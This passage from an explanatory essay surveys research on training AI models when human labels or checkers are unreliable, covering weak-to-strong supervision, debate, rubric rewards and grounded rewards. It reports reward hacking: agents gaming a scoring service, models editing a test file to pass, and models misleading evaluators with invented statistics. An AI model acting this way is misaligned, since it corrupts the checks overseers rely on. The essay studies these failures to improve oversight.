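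so the new label still favours A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 31% and the new label favours B.

This method reached a PGR of 0.78. But when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own preference data, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they failed to elicit clear enough preferences from the larger model. The agents' best method did transfer to judging solutions in mathematics and programming, but the second method they tried worked only in mathematics.

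The 0.97 also depended on correct labels, even though the student never trained on them. Each time an agent submitted predictions, a scoring service compared them with the hidden answers and returned a PGR. Agents could submit as often as they liked and keep the methods that scored best, which would be impossible on a task where the answers are unknown. Some agents also cheated by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the programming task, they ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and they recommend testing agents' ideas on new datasets.

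Still, the agents made fast progress on a research problem once they had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which Anthropic says builds on the earlier experiment, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten known faults in models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours but could not refine their ideas through experiments. The agents again had a score to improve, because these faults have public benchmarks.

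Researchers rarely publish ideas that failed, but the agents logged all of theirs. Wen and colleagues also suggest training future research agents on those logs.

### Easy problems as training for hard ones

A developer can avoid unreliable labels by training the model only on questions that people can label well. The developer hopes that whatever makes the model answer these easier questions correctly will also work on harder ones that its supervisors couldn't answer.

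Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found this worked surprisingly well. They defined "hard" in seven ways:

- the school grade of the question
- an expert's rating of its difficulty
- the kind of thinking it requires, from remembering to evaluating
- the length of the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
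- how hard other models found it to learn

These measures often disagreed about which questions were hard, but models did worse on the harder questions by every one of them. The researchers then compared a model that had seen only easy examples with one that had seen hard examples and one that had seen none:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none),

where each term is a score on hard questions. With Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the result was usually between 70% and 100%.

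PGR uses the supervisor's score as its baseline, so it can be positive even when the weak labels make the large model worse. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, which gives a PGR of 50%. The PGR would be the same if the large model could have scored 72% with no training. Measured from that untrained score, the result is (70 − 72)/(80 − 72), or −25%.

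In many of the tests, the easy training data was only ten examples in the prompt. Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics, so they must mostly have helped it use what it already knew. This also explains why easy data can be better to buy. Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. Easy data gave better results on hard questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. The reviews of Humanity's Last Exam suggest that expert questions can have error rates that high.

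The widest difference in difficulty they tested was between third-grade and college science. Third-grade examples recovered 57% of the performance gap, compared with 74% for eighth-grade examples, so the size of the difference matters. All the questions were ones people could already answer, and some may have been in the models' training data. The researchers say their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

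Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, expected a model's ability to check solutions to carry over to hard problems better than its ability to solve them. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained an evaluator to judge solution steps on levels 1 to 3, then used it to score attempts at levels 4 and 5, for which the model had neither solutions nor answers. Using the evaluator to help choose among many attempts worked better than a simple majority vote, and the improvement was larger on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

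The evaluator was less useful as a reward for reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, or about seven more problems out of roughly 260. Better starting data raised the hard score from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems. Under a different training method, including the hard problems lowered the hard score to 10.7%. The paper's headline score of 34.0% covers all five levels, so it mostly reflects easy problems.

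The models were small, and today's systems solve far harder mathematics. But even the level 5 problems are from school competitions, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems beyond human ability.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then used it to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the classifier ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the 8-billion-parameter version, it did so 67% of the time. The larger model's result is encouraging, but nobody would have known which result to expect without labelled examples of malicious commands.

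### Help for the human supervisor

People can also become better supervisors with help from a model. To test this, researchers need a task that the supervisors can't do alone but that someone else can grade. Anthropic used a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and experts. The ordinary people use the model to produce the best answers they can without consulting the experts, who judge the answers at the end.

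In Anthropic's 2022 experiment with an unreliable chatbot, published answer keys took the experts' place. Participants answered exam questions on specialised subjects, and questions about 5,000-word stories that they had only five minutes to read:

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
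| Four people with the model, combined by a weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants learned to cross-examine the model by restarting the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim, asking about each answer separately, and requesting quotes they could find in the story. They came to trust the model more on facts than on arithmetic.

The result is weaker than it looks in the table. Anthropic removed two of the ten participants because they did better alone than the model did. This preserved the design but may have hidden cases where the model's help was useless. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked.

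Their confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When the combined vote gave an exam answer the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time, so a developer who kept only those labels would still have nearly one in five wrong. The participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they didn't know the subject, which is the kind of mistake a student model can learn to copy.

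A model can give more targeted help by writing a critique that points out a specific flaw. A reader might take a day to work through a long proof and still miss the error. But if the model points out that line 212 divides by x − y, and that x and y can be equal, the reader can confirm the problem in a minute. Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people reviewing summaries notice flaws they would otherwise have missed.

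Critiques work less well if the reader can't check them either. A convincing but mistaken critique could make someone reject a correct proof. The developer could train another model to help people judge critiques, and so on, but each level depends on people being able to judge the one above it. Critiques haven't solved the weak-to-strong problem so far. Before the Claude agents took over, the human researchers tuned four methods, including training the strong model to write critiques for the weak one, and none recovered more than 23% of the gap.

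### Debate between models

In a debate, two models defend different answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. If one model makes a false claim, the other has a reason to expose it. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and may be persuasive even when it is wrong.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story with help from debaters who could quote from it. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they relied on a single human consultant. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges in 40% of cases. Debate gave no benefit when AI models filled these roles, as judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single consultant. The models quoted less useful evidence than people did and often repeated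 themselves. They were also bad at defending wrong answers, so a single AI consultant was less dangerous than a human one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges were more accurate with debate between models than with consultancy, and that stronger debaters made debate work better. Letting the judges ask questions didn't raise their accuracy. Judges most often reached a wrong verdict because the debater with the right answer made a weak argument, usually by choosing poor quotes. This suggests better models should help, as long as they improve at defending the truth at least as fast as they improve at defending mistakes.

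*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this by training a model to win debates against itself. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. Training consultants to be more persuasive didn't make judges more accurate.

The same paper tested possible reasons for debate's advantage. Judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant. Accuracy rose to 72% when the judge assessed a consultant for each side separately and the experimenters combined the results, and to 75% when the judge read both sides together, although neither consultant had responded to the other. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing the best evidence for both answers, and less from the rebuttals.

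A debate judge's verdict can serve as a training label, whether the judge is a person or a model. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that human judges of debates about disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o and 70.7% for a model with only 7 billion parameters. A developer could therefore have a small model judge millions of debates cheaply, but about three in ten of the labels would be wrong.

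*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) considers using judged debates to train models that answer questions about images. The models debate only when they disagree, which saves the judge effort but means that nobody looks for mistakes the models share. Debate again led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and more accurate models won more often. The paper warns that when a debater with the right answer fails to convince the judge, the debate becomes unreliable training data.

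In the story experiments, the judge mainly lacked information. The debaters could read the story, and a short quote from it could answer the question. A judge of research-level work would also lack skill. Someone who doesn't understand the mathematics can't tell which of two quoted lemmas matters, so the success with stories doesn't show that debate would work for research.

### Labels without a supervisor

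If the supervisor's main job is to bring out what the model already knows, a developer might do without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples as true or false by searching for the set of labels that fit together best. They scored each set D by

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. To compute it, the researchers hide one label at a time, show the model the rest, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives the hidden labels. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90%, the total is 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and the model gives each one 60%, the total is about −2.04. α sets the weight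 of predictability relative to contradictions.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, since even 100 examples have about 10³⁰ possible labellings. Instead, the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that improves the score, and occasionally one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck on a set that no single change would improve.

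The researchers then trained models on the finished labels. These models judged solutions to school mathematics problems correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. When judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, models trained on the model's own labels were correct 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for models trained on ordinary human labels.

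Another test had models guess whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, a task at which they already beat people. People were right 60% of the time. A model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels. Training on human labels led to lower accuracy, which is direct evidence that a model can have a skill that its supervisors' labels don't fully bring out. The model presumably learned this skill from text whose authors mention their gender.

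The method also worked for training a full assistant. The researchers used 5,000 pairs of responses to build two reward models, one with labels from the untuned version of Claude Sonnet 4 and the other with Anthropic's human labels. The two resulting assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming.

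People still had to specify what they wanted by asking which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The method works only if the model already represents the concept clearly. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model which poem was better, but the question didn't mention the sun, and the model's labels matched the preference no better than chance.

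*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work, and argues that debate and some forms of repeated self-training are related to them. All of them favour answers that are likely as a set under the original model. The paper calls that model the best practical starting point for judging which answers belong together, because it was trained on the largest available body of data. The risk is that if the original model has learned a mistaken theory, answers based on that theory will also fit together well.

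Canavan and colleagues tested how easily a search for consistent labels can find the wrong concept. They didn't test Wen and colleagues' method, but they included a cheaper related method that produces labels of similar accuracy. In one experiment, the model had to identify correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Classifiers trained on easy examples made the same mistake.

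The methods also failed to detect questions they couldn't answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, and every method without access to correct labels produced about as much confidence on the opinions as on the mathematics. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

The researchers could see all these failures because they had kept the correct labels for the test. On a problem that no expert can solve, labels that track the truth would look as good as labels that track some other consistent idea until something outside the model contradicted one set.

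## What can stand in for a checker where quality is a matter of judgement?

No program can detect a dull story or careless medical advice the way Lean detects a false proof. To train models for such work, developers usually write down what good work looks like and have another model grade each attempt against that standard. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the method is cheap enough for reinforcement learning. But the written standard may leave out something important, and the grading model may misjudge.

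### From a rubric to a reward

Each criterion in a rubric carries a number of points. A model judge reads an attempt and decides which criteria it meets, and a program adds up the points. Imagine that a parent's six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C, and the parent asks a model which medicine to give. A doctor might write four criteria, as in this invented example:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
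|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a fever at this age needs urgent medical care | +6 | yes | no |
| Explains how to take the temperature reliably | +2 | no | yes |
| Uses plain language | +2 | yes | yes |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −5 | no | yes |

An answer can earn at most 10 points. Answer A earns 8, for a reward of 0.8. Answer B earns 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, which the developer can count as a reward of 0. If these are the only two answers in the group, A gets a push of +1 and B gets −1.

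Rubrics give partial credit, so a model can learn from a group of attempts even when none of them is good. But they miss errors that their criteria don't cover. For example, answer A would still have received 0.8 if it had invented a side effect.

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is a collection of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used it to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries Google shows with its search results. The rubrics for these contained 41,180 criteria, typically about 12 per answer but sometimes as many as 48. About 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and the rest came from 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations. Roughly 30% described something the answer should avoid.

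### How far physicians agree

Physicians also used the consensus criteria to grade models' answers, usually with two physicians deciding independently whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians who gave that verdict at random, equally often, would have disagreed on

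2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 35%

of cases. This comparison is rough, because some criteria are easier to meet than others, but it suggests that the real physicians agreed only moderately better than chance.

Most of the variation in verdicts, 81.8%, depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between physicians for 2.4%, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Developers could therefore get somewhat more consistent labels by writing fuller questions, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

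Model judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *MeditronFO* (2026) measured 0.698 between individual physicians and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and 0.672 between one physician and another. That makes the model a reasonable substitute for one more physician, but not necessarily a better judge of medicine. A judge that always gives the typical physician's verdict will agree with individual physicians more than they agree with each other, because it doesn't share their quirks.

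The comparison also covers only the consensus criteria. On the criteria for specific conversations, which make up most of the rubrics, *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual judge. A model's score therefore depends partly on which judge the developer picks.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is valid, but the software Lean can't check a proof written in ordinary language until someone translates it into code. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade such proofs directly, without a reference solution.

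They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The grader then learned to write a report on each proof's problems and give a score. Its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the grader's score and s is the mathematician's.

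This reward gives full marks to a grader that correctly scores a flawed proof 0, even if the grader made up the flaws in its report. So mathematicians also scored some of the reports, and the researchers used those scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. The real improvement may have been smaller, because the grader had been trained to get high marks from the meta-verifier.

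The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

If the model writes a fatally flawed proof and correctly explains the flaw, it gets 0.24. If it says the same proof is complete, it gets 0. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1, so the model gains a little by reporting a mistake and much more by fixing it.

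As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and mathematicians took longer to label them. The researchers eventually automated the labelling. The grader wrote many independent reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier checked every flaw they mentioned. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof got a 1. The last two rounds of training used no human labels. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they don't give a figure.

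Repeated checking works well against flaws that the grader sometimes notices. If each report has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 independent reports all miss it is less than one in a million. Repeated checking doesn't help with flaws that the grader never recognises.

On the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed the final proofs. So a model grader can help train a model that beats the best human contestants, at least on competition problems.

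Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. It first imitated 7,500 of the larger model's proofs, then practised on about 5,000 competition problems with rubrics written by Gemini 3 Pro. One rubric gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. The model scored 40% on olympiad-level proof problems, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem, which is close to Gemini 3 Pro's score. Other models supplied the demonstrations, rubrics and grades, but people wrote the problems.

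Researchers are also combining this approach with formal proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to help train graders that check each step of a proof written in ordinary language.

General-purpose models are less reliable graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors of chosen severity in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts and models then marked the 48 resulting solutions out of 7. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, two experts agreed at 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and without them the best model reached only 0.53. Some models also marked too high. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, gave about two points too many on average.

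Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading by having a model argue for each possible mark and then judge those arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from about 0.45 to 0.63, but the method needs a reference solution. Several of the models they tested are now well behind the best, and specialised training like DeepSeek's may help. Still, the drop without a reference solution is worrying, because open problems have none.

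### Changing the rubric during training

A rubric can stop being useful when a model trains on it for too long. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write fiction. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve when rated by a stronger judge. When the researchers trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the models kept improving on it, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

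They made two changes. Instead of scoring each story separately, a frozen copy of the original model compared every pair of stories in a group. Each story's reward was the share of the others it beat:

R = wins / (G − 1),

where G is the number of stories. With eight stories, one that beats five of the others gets 5/7, or about 0.71. The average reward is always one half, so it can't creep up to the maximum. For the same reason, it can't reveal whether the whole group is bad.

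The researchers also added the criteria one at a time, every 100 steps for fiction and every 50 for health. The newest criterion got half the weight and the earlier ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria, each of the first four counted for 1/8. The model therefore had to keep adapting to new criteria while still meeting the old ones.

The table compares each version with the original model:

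| Rubric and reward | Fiction: win rate | HealthBench: improvement | HealthBench consensus criteria: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Growing rubric, separate scores | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Comparisons made most of the difference in fiction, while the growing rubric made most of the difference in health. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because a judge can score a criterion such as "lists all side effects" by looking at one answer, but can recognise a clear plot more easily next to a confusing one. The 13 health criteria came from HealthBench's rubrics, so the model was trained on much the same standards it was tested on.

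Model judges produced all the figures in the table, but three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs, also preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. The model was still small and had started from a low level. It beat an untrained model with 14 billion parameters only 28% of the time, up from 2% before training.

### Published work as the standard

All of this relies on judges recognising good work. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They took well-written academic papers, removed one section from each, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 which version was better. The judges preferred the model's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used model-generated rubrics, they preferred the model's version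 every time.

Those rubrics checked whether a section covered the paper's claims, methods and results. A replacement that squeezed in the whole paper therefore scored well, while the original lost points for details its author had deliberately left out. A model trained on these rewards would learn to write worse introductions.

Li and colleagues instead assumed that the published version was better and searched for rubrics that scored it higher. They repeatedly showed a model its instructions for writing rubrics, along with cases where the resulting rubrics had favoured machine-written text, and asked it to improve the instructions. On five papers kept out of the search, the human sections went from 4.2 points below the machine-written ones to 2.8 points above. The new rubrics rewarded authors for choosing what to include and keeping it short. They also favoured human text by a larger margin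 when the human paper was better written, which suggests that they weren't just detecting human authorship.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on these rubrics. After one round, it scored 11.0 on a scale where the human originals score 10. But on a new set of rubrics targeting the trained model's remaining faults, its score fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0. It had partly learned to satisfy the first rubrics at the expense of other qualities. A second round that included the new rubrics fixed this.

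The model's lowest score on any of three sets of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 9.6 for writing paper sections. A single round of training raised its score for continuing stories by respected authors from 2.8 to 8.2. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 16 of 18 sections of their own papers and 19 of 20 stories. These tests were small and the researchers were the judges, though the margins were large. The model's score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9, possibly because the judge used in training was too weak.

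Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, did without written criteria. They trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human work from the main model's work. The main model's reward was

R = C · D,

where C is 1 if the work passes an ordinary check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced it.

If people produce something with frequency h and the model with frequency m, an ideal discriminator gives

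D = h / (h + m).

In one experiment, about 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than 50% of those from a model trained only to win a judge's approval. Based on tone alone, D for an ominous story would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, so training would make such stories rarer. D is one half for every story once the model produces each kind as often as people do.

In an experiment on fixing bugs, the model's success rate rose from 50% to 65%, and its fixes stayed as small as a programmer's. A model trained only with tests often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to. For story writing, a model judge's preference served as the check, and the share of stories that another judge preferred to human ones rose from 2% to 22%.

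The discriminator also reduced cheating. In an arithmetic task, the model could pass by editing the file that tested its answer. Models trained only to pass the test cheated on over 96% of problems. With the discriminator, the rate was about 1%, and the share of problems solved honestly rose from 20% to 60%. The example solutions came from another AI model, and the discriminator worked even though 10% of them cheated.

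### Persuasive wrong answers

Judges often rely on superficial features, commonly length. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the main model's stories grew and shrank erratically during training. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead worked better. Li and colleagues found that without a length limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores.

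People can also be misled. In the RLHF experiment discussed earlier, Wen and colleagues found that training made models' answers more convincing but hardly more accurate. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters on 250 reading questions and 250 programming problems. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

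The researchers tried three rewards:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after | Rise in approval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: model of careful human verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Reading: model of people's preferences in general chat | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

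The programming reward used simple tests, modelled on the two or three that evaluators usually wrote themselves. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. A developer who chose the reward that best predicted human approval would therefore have chosen the simple tests over a measure of actual correctness.

The trained models learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

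The reward seems to explain the results, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. Carelessness doesn't explain them, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. Model judges that learn from human approval could also be misled, and agreement between judges and people wouldn't reveal this if the same wrong answers convinced both.

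### Does skill with checkable tasks carry over?

These problems would matter less if training on mathematics and programming also improved a model's judgement elsewhere. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that it does, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He gives evidence from several fields:

- **Conceptual reasoning.** The nonprofit Redwood Research asked experts to score over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, then compared models' scores with theirs. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.
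- **Research taste.** One benchmark asks models to design experiments that improve an AI system with as little computing as possible. Progress sped up around the start of 2026.
- **Law.** GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%.

This is good evidence of rapid progress, but not of what caused it. AI companies also pay lawyers and other experts to write training tasks and rubrics, so better legal work needn't come from practice in mathematics. The test of research taste measures how well the resulting system performs, which is much easier to check than taste usually is. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

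The best evidence against automatic transfer comes from experiments that change only the training. Training with tests alone made Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing model more accurate, but it also made the model's changes less like a programmer's. In the experiment discussed earlier, Chen and colleagues found that training models to solve problems didn't reliably make them better at recognising correct solutions. Shao and colleagues report a similar problem in mathematics, where models trained to get final answers right often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

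Li and colleagues found that an AI agent was weak at choosing problems when they asked it to create a difficult but fair test for other agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the test the agent made alone, compared with 65.9 and 84.4 on two tests made with a person's detailed directions and choice of source material. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent ran alone only once and chose its own subject. But the agent could write, run and revise a test without help, and it mainly lacked a sense of what was worth testing.

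Most of these experiments used small or mid-sized models, and transfer could be stronger in the largest ones. For now, there is much stronger evidence that models are getting better at judgement than that training on checkable tasks is the reason.

### Agreeing with experts and surpassing them

Redwood's benchmark rewards agreement with experts, which is a poor measure of whether a model has surpassed them. Suppose experts correctly decide whether an argument is sound 80% of the time. The benchmark would rank a model that copies their judgements above one that is always right, because the latter would agree with the experts on only 80% of arguments.

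Li and colleagues' method has the same limit. It assumes that published experts write better than the model, and it stops when the search can't find rubrics that favour the experts. If the model wrote better, the search would look for rubrics that penalise the improvement. Todd mentions a New York Times quiz in which readers preferred AI-written text to that of famous authors more than half the time. The readers may have been right, or misled like the judges who preferred machine-written introductions, and their preference alone can't show which.

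A discriminator also pulls a model towards human work, so any improvement beyond human work has to come from the check combined with it. Damani and colleagues' model could fix more bugs because tests rewarded successful fixes, while the discriminator kept its style familiar.

Rubrics leave more room for improvement. Physicians can list twelve things a good answer should include even if they rarely manage all twelve themselves, and a model that includes them all surpasses the physicians by their own standard. DeepSeekMath-V2 could outscore every Putnam contestant because mathematicians can recognise a valid proof that they wouldn't have found. But a rubric gives no credit for something the people who wrote it consider wrong. In 1980, a rubric for treating stomach ulcers would probably have awarded points for advice about stress and might have deducted points for recommending antibiotics.

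## Can experiments and real events supply answers no expert has?

Experiments and real events can supply rewards in fields where no program can check an answer and the experts may be wrong. For example, if advice about stomach ulcers in 1980 had been rewarded according to whether patients' ulcers healed and stayed away, instead of according to a rubric, recommending antibiotics would have scored well.

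### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for training models this way in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They distinguish between judging a proposal and measuring its result. An expert who scores a model's advice before anyone has acted on it is making what they call a prejudgement. A model that learns from such scores can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue.

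Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which depend on what happens after a model acts. People can still provide these. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while a chef who only reads the recipe doesn't. Silver and Sutton also point out that experts reason with the assumptions of their time. A model trained on human thinking from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and one trained on thinking from 300 years ago might have explained it in Newtonian terms. People overcame each set of assumptions by running experiments and observing the results, and Silver and Sutton argue that models will have to do the same.

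DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored every Putnam contestant with the help of a grader trained on mathematicians' marks, so it is an overstatement to say that human judgement puts an impenetrable ceiling on a model's performance. The argument for such a ceiling is strongest where experts share a mistaken belief, as doctors once did about the cause of ulcers.

A measurement can be a poor stand-in for what people want. Silver and Sutton list resting heart rate, exam results, profit and likes among the possible rewards. A health assistant rewarded for lowering heart rates could recommend heart-slowing drugs to people who don't need them. Silver and Sutton suggest combining several measurements according to the user's goal, then adjusting the combination when users are dissatisfied. The reward would then depend partly on human approval again, though users would at least be judging results they had experienced.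 Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this approach doesn't guarantee the right goals.

Trial and error can also be dangerous. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of bad games without harming anyone, but a medical model can't learn about doses by trying them at random on patients. Silver and Sutton concede that people would have fewer chances to intervene when a model acts in the world for long periods, and that a model may be harder to interpret if it moves away from human ways of thinking.

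The most serious objection for data collection is that experiments can be slow. *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, a post on a personal blog, argues that a model that reasons faster doesn't help if the laboratory takes six months to run a trial. That goes a little too far, since a better model might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. But Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, similarly contrasts mathematics, where checking costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Silver and Sutton accept that real trials take time, but count this as a possible safety benefit because it could slow down AI systems that improve themselves.

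### AlphaFold's measured answers

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, shows how much a model can learn from measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but no expert can tell how the chain will fold by looking at that order.

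AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been adding to since 1971. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, writes that working out a single structure in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at an average of $100,000, the collection would have cost

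170,000 × $100,000 = $17 billion,

or more than twenty times what Mercor raised in November 2026. DeepMind could use it for free.

AlphaFold was trained to match the measured positions of each protein's atoms, so its target was better than any expert's guess. The people who recorded those positions couldn't have predicted them, just as Brahe couldn't have predicted the planetary positions in his tables. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, around 1,200 for every structure in the training data.

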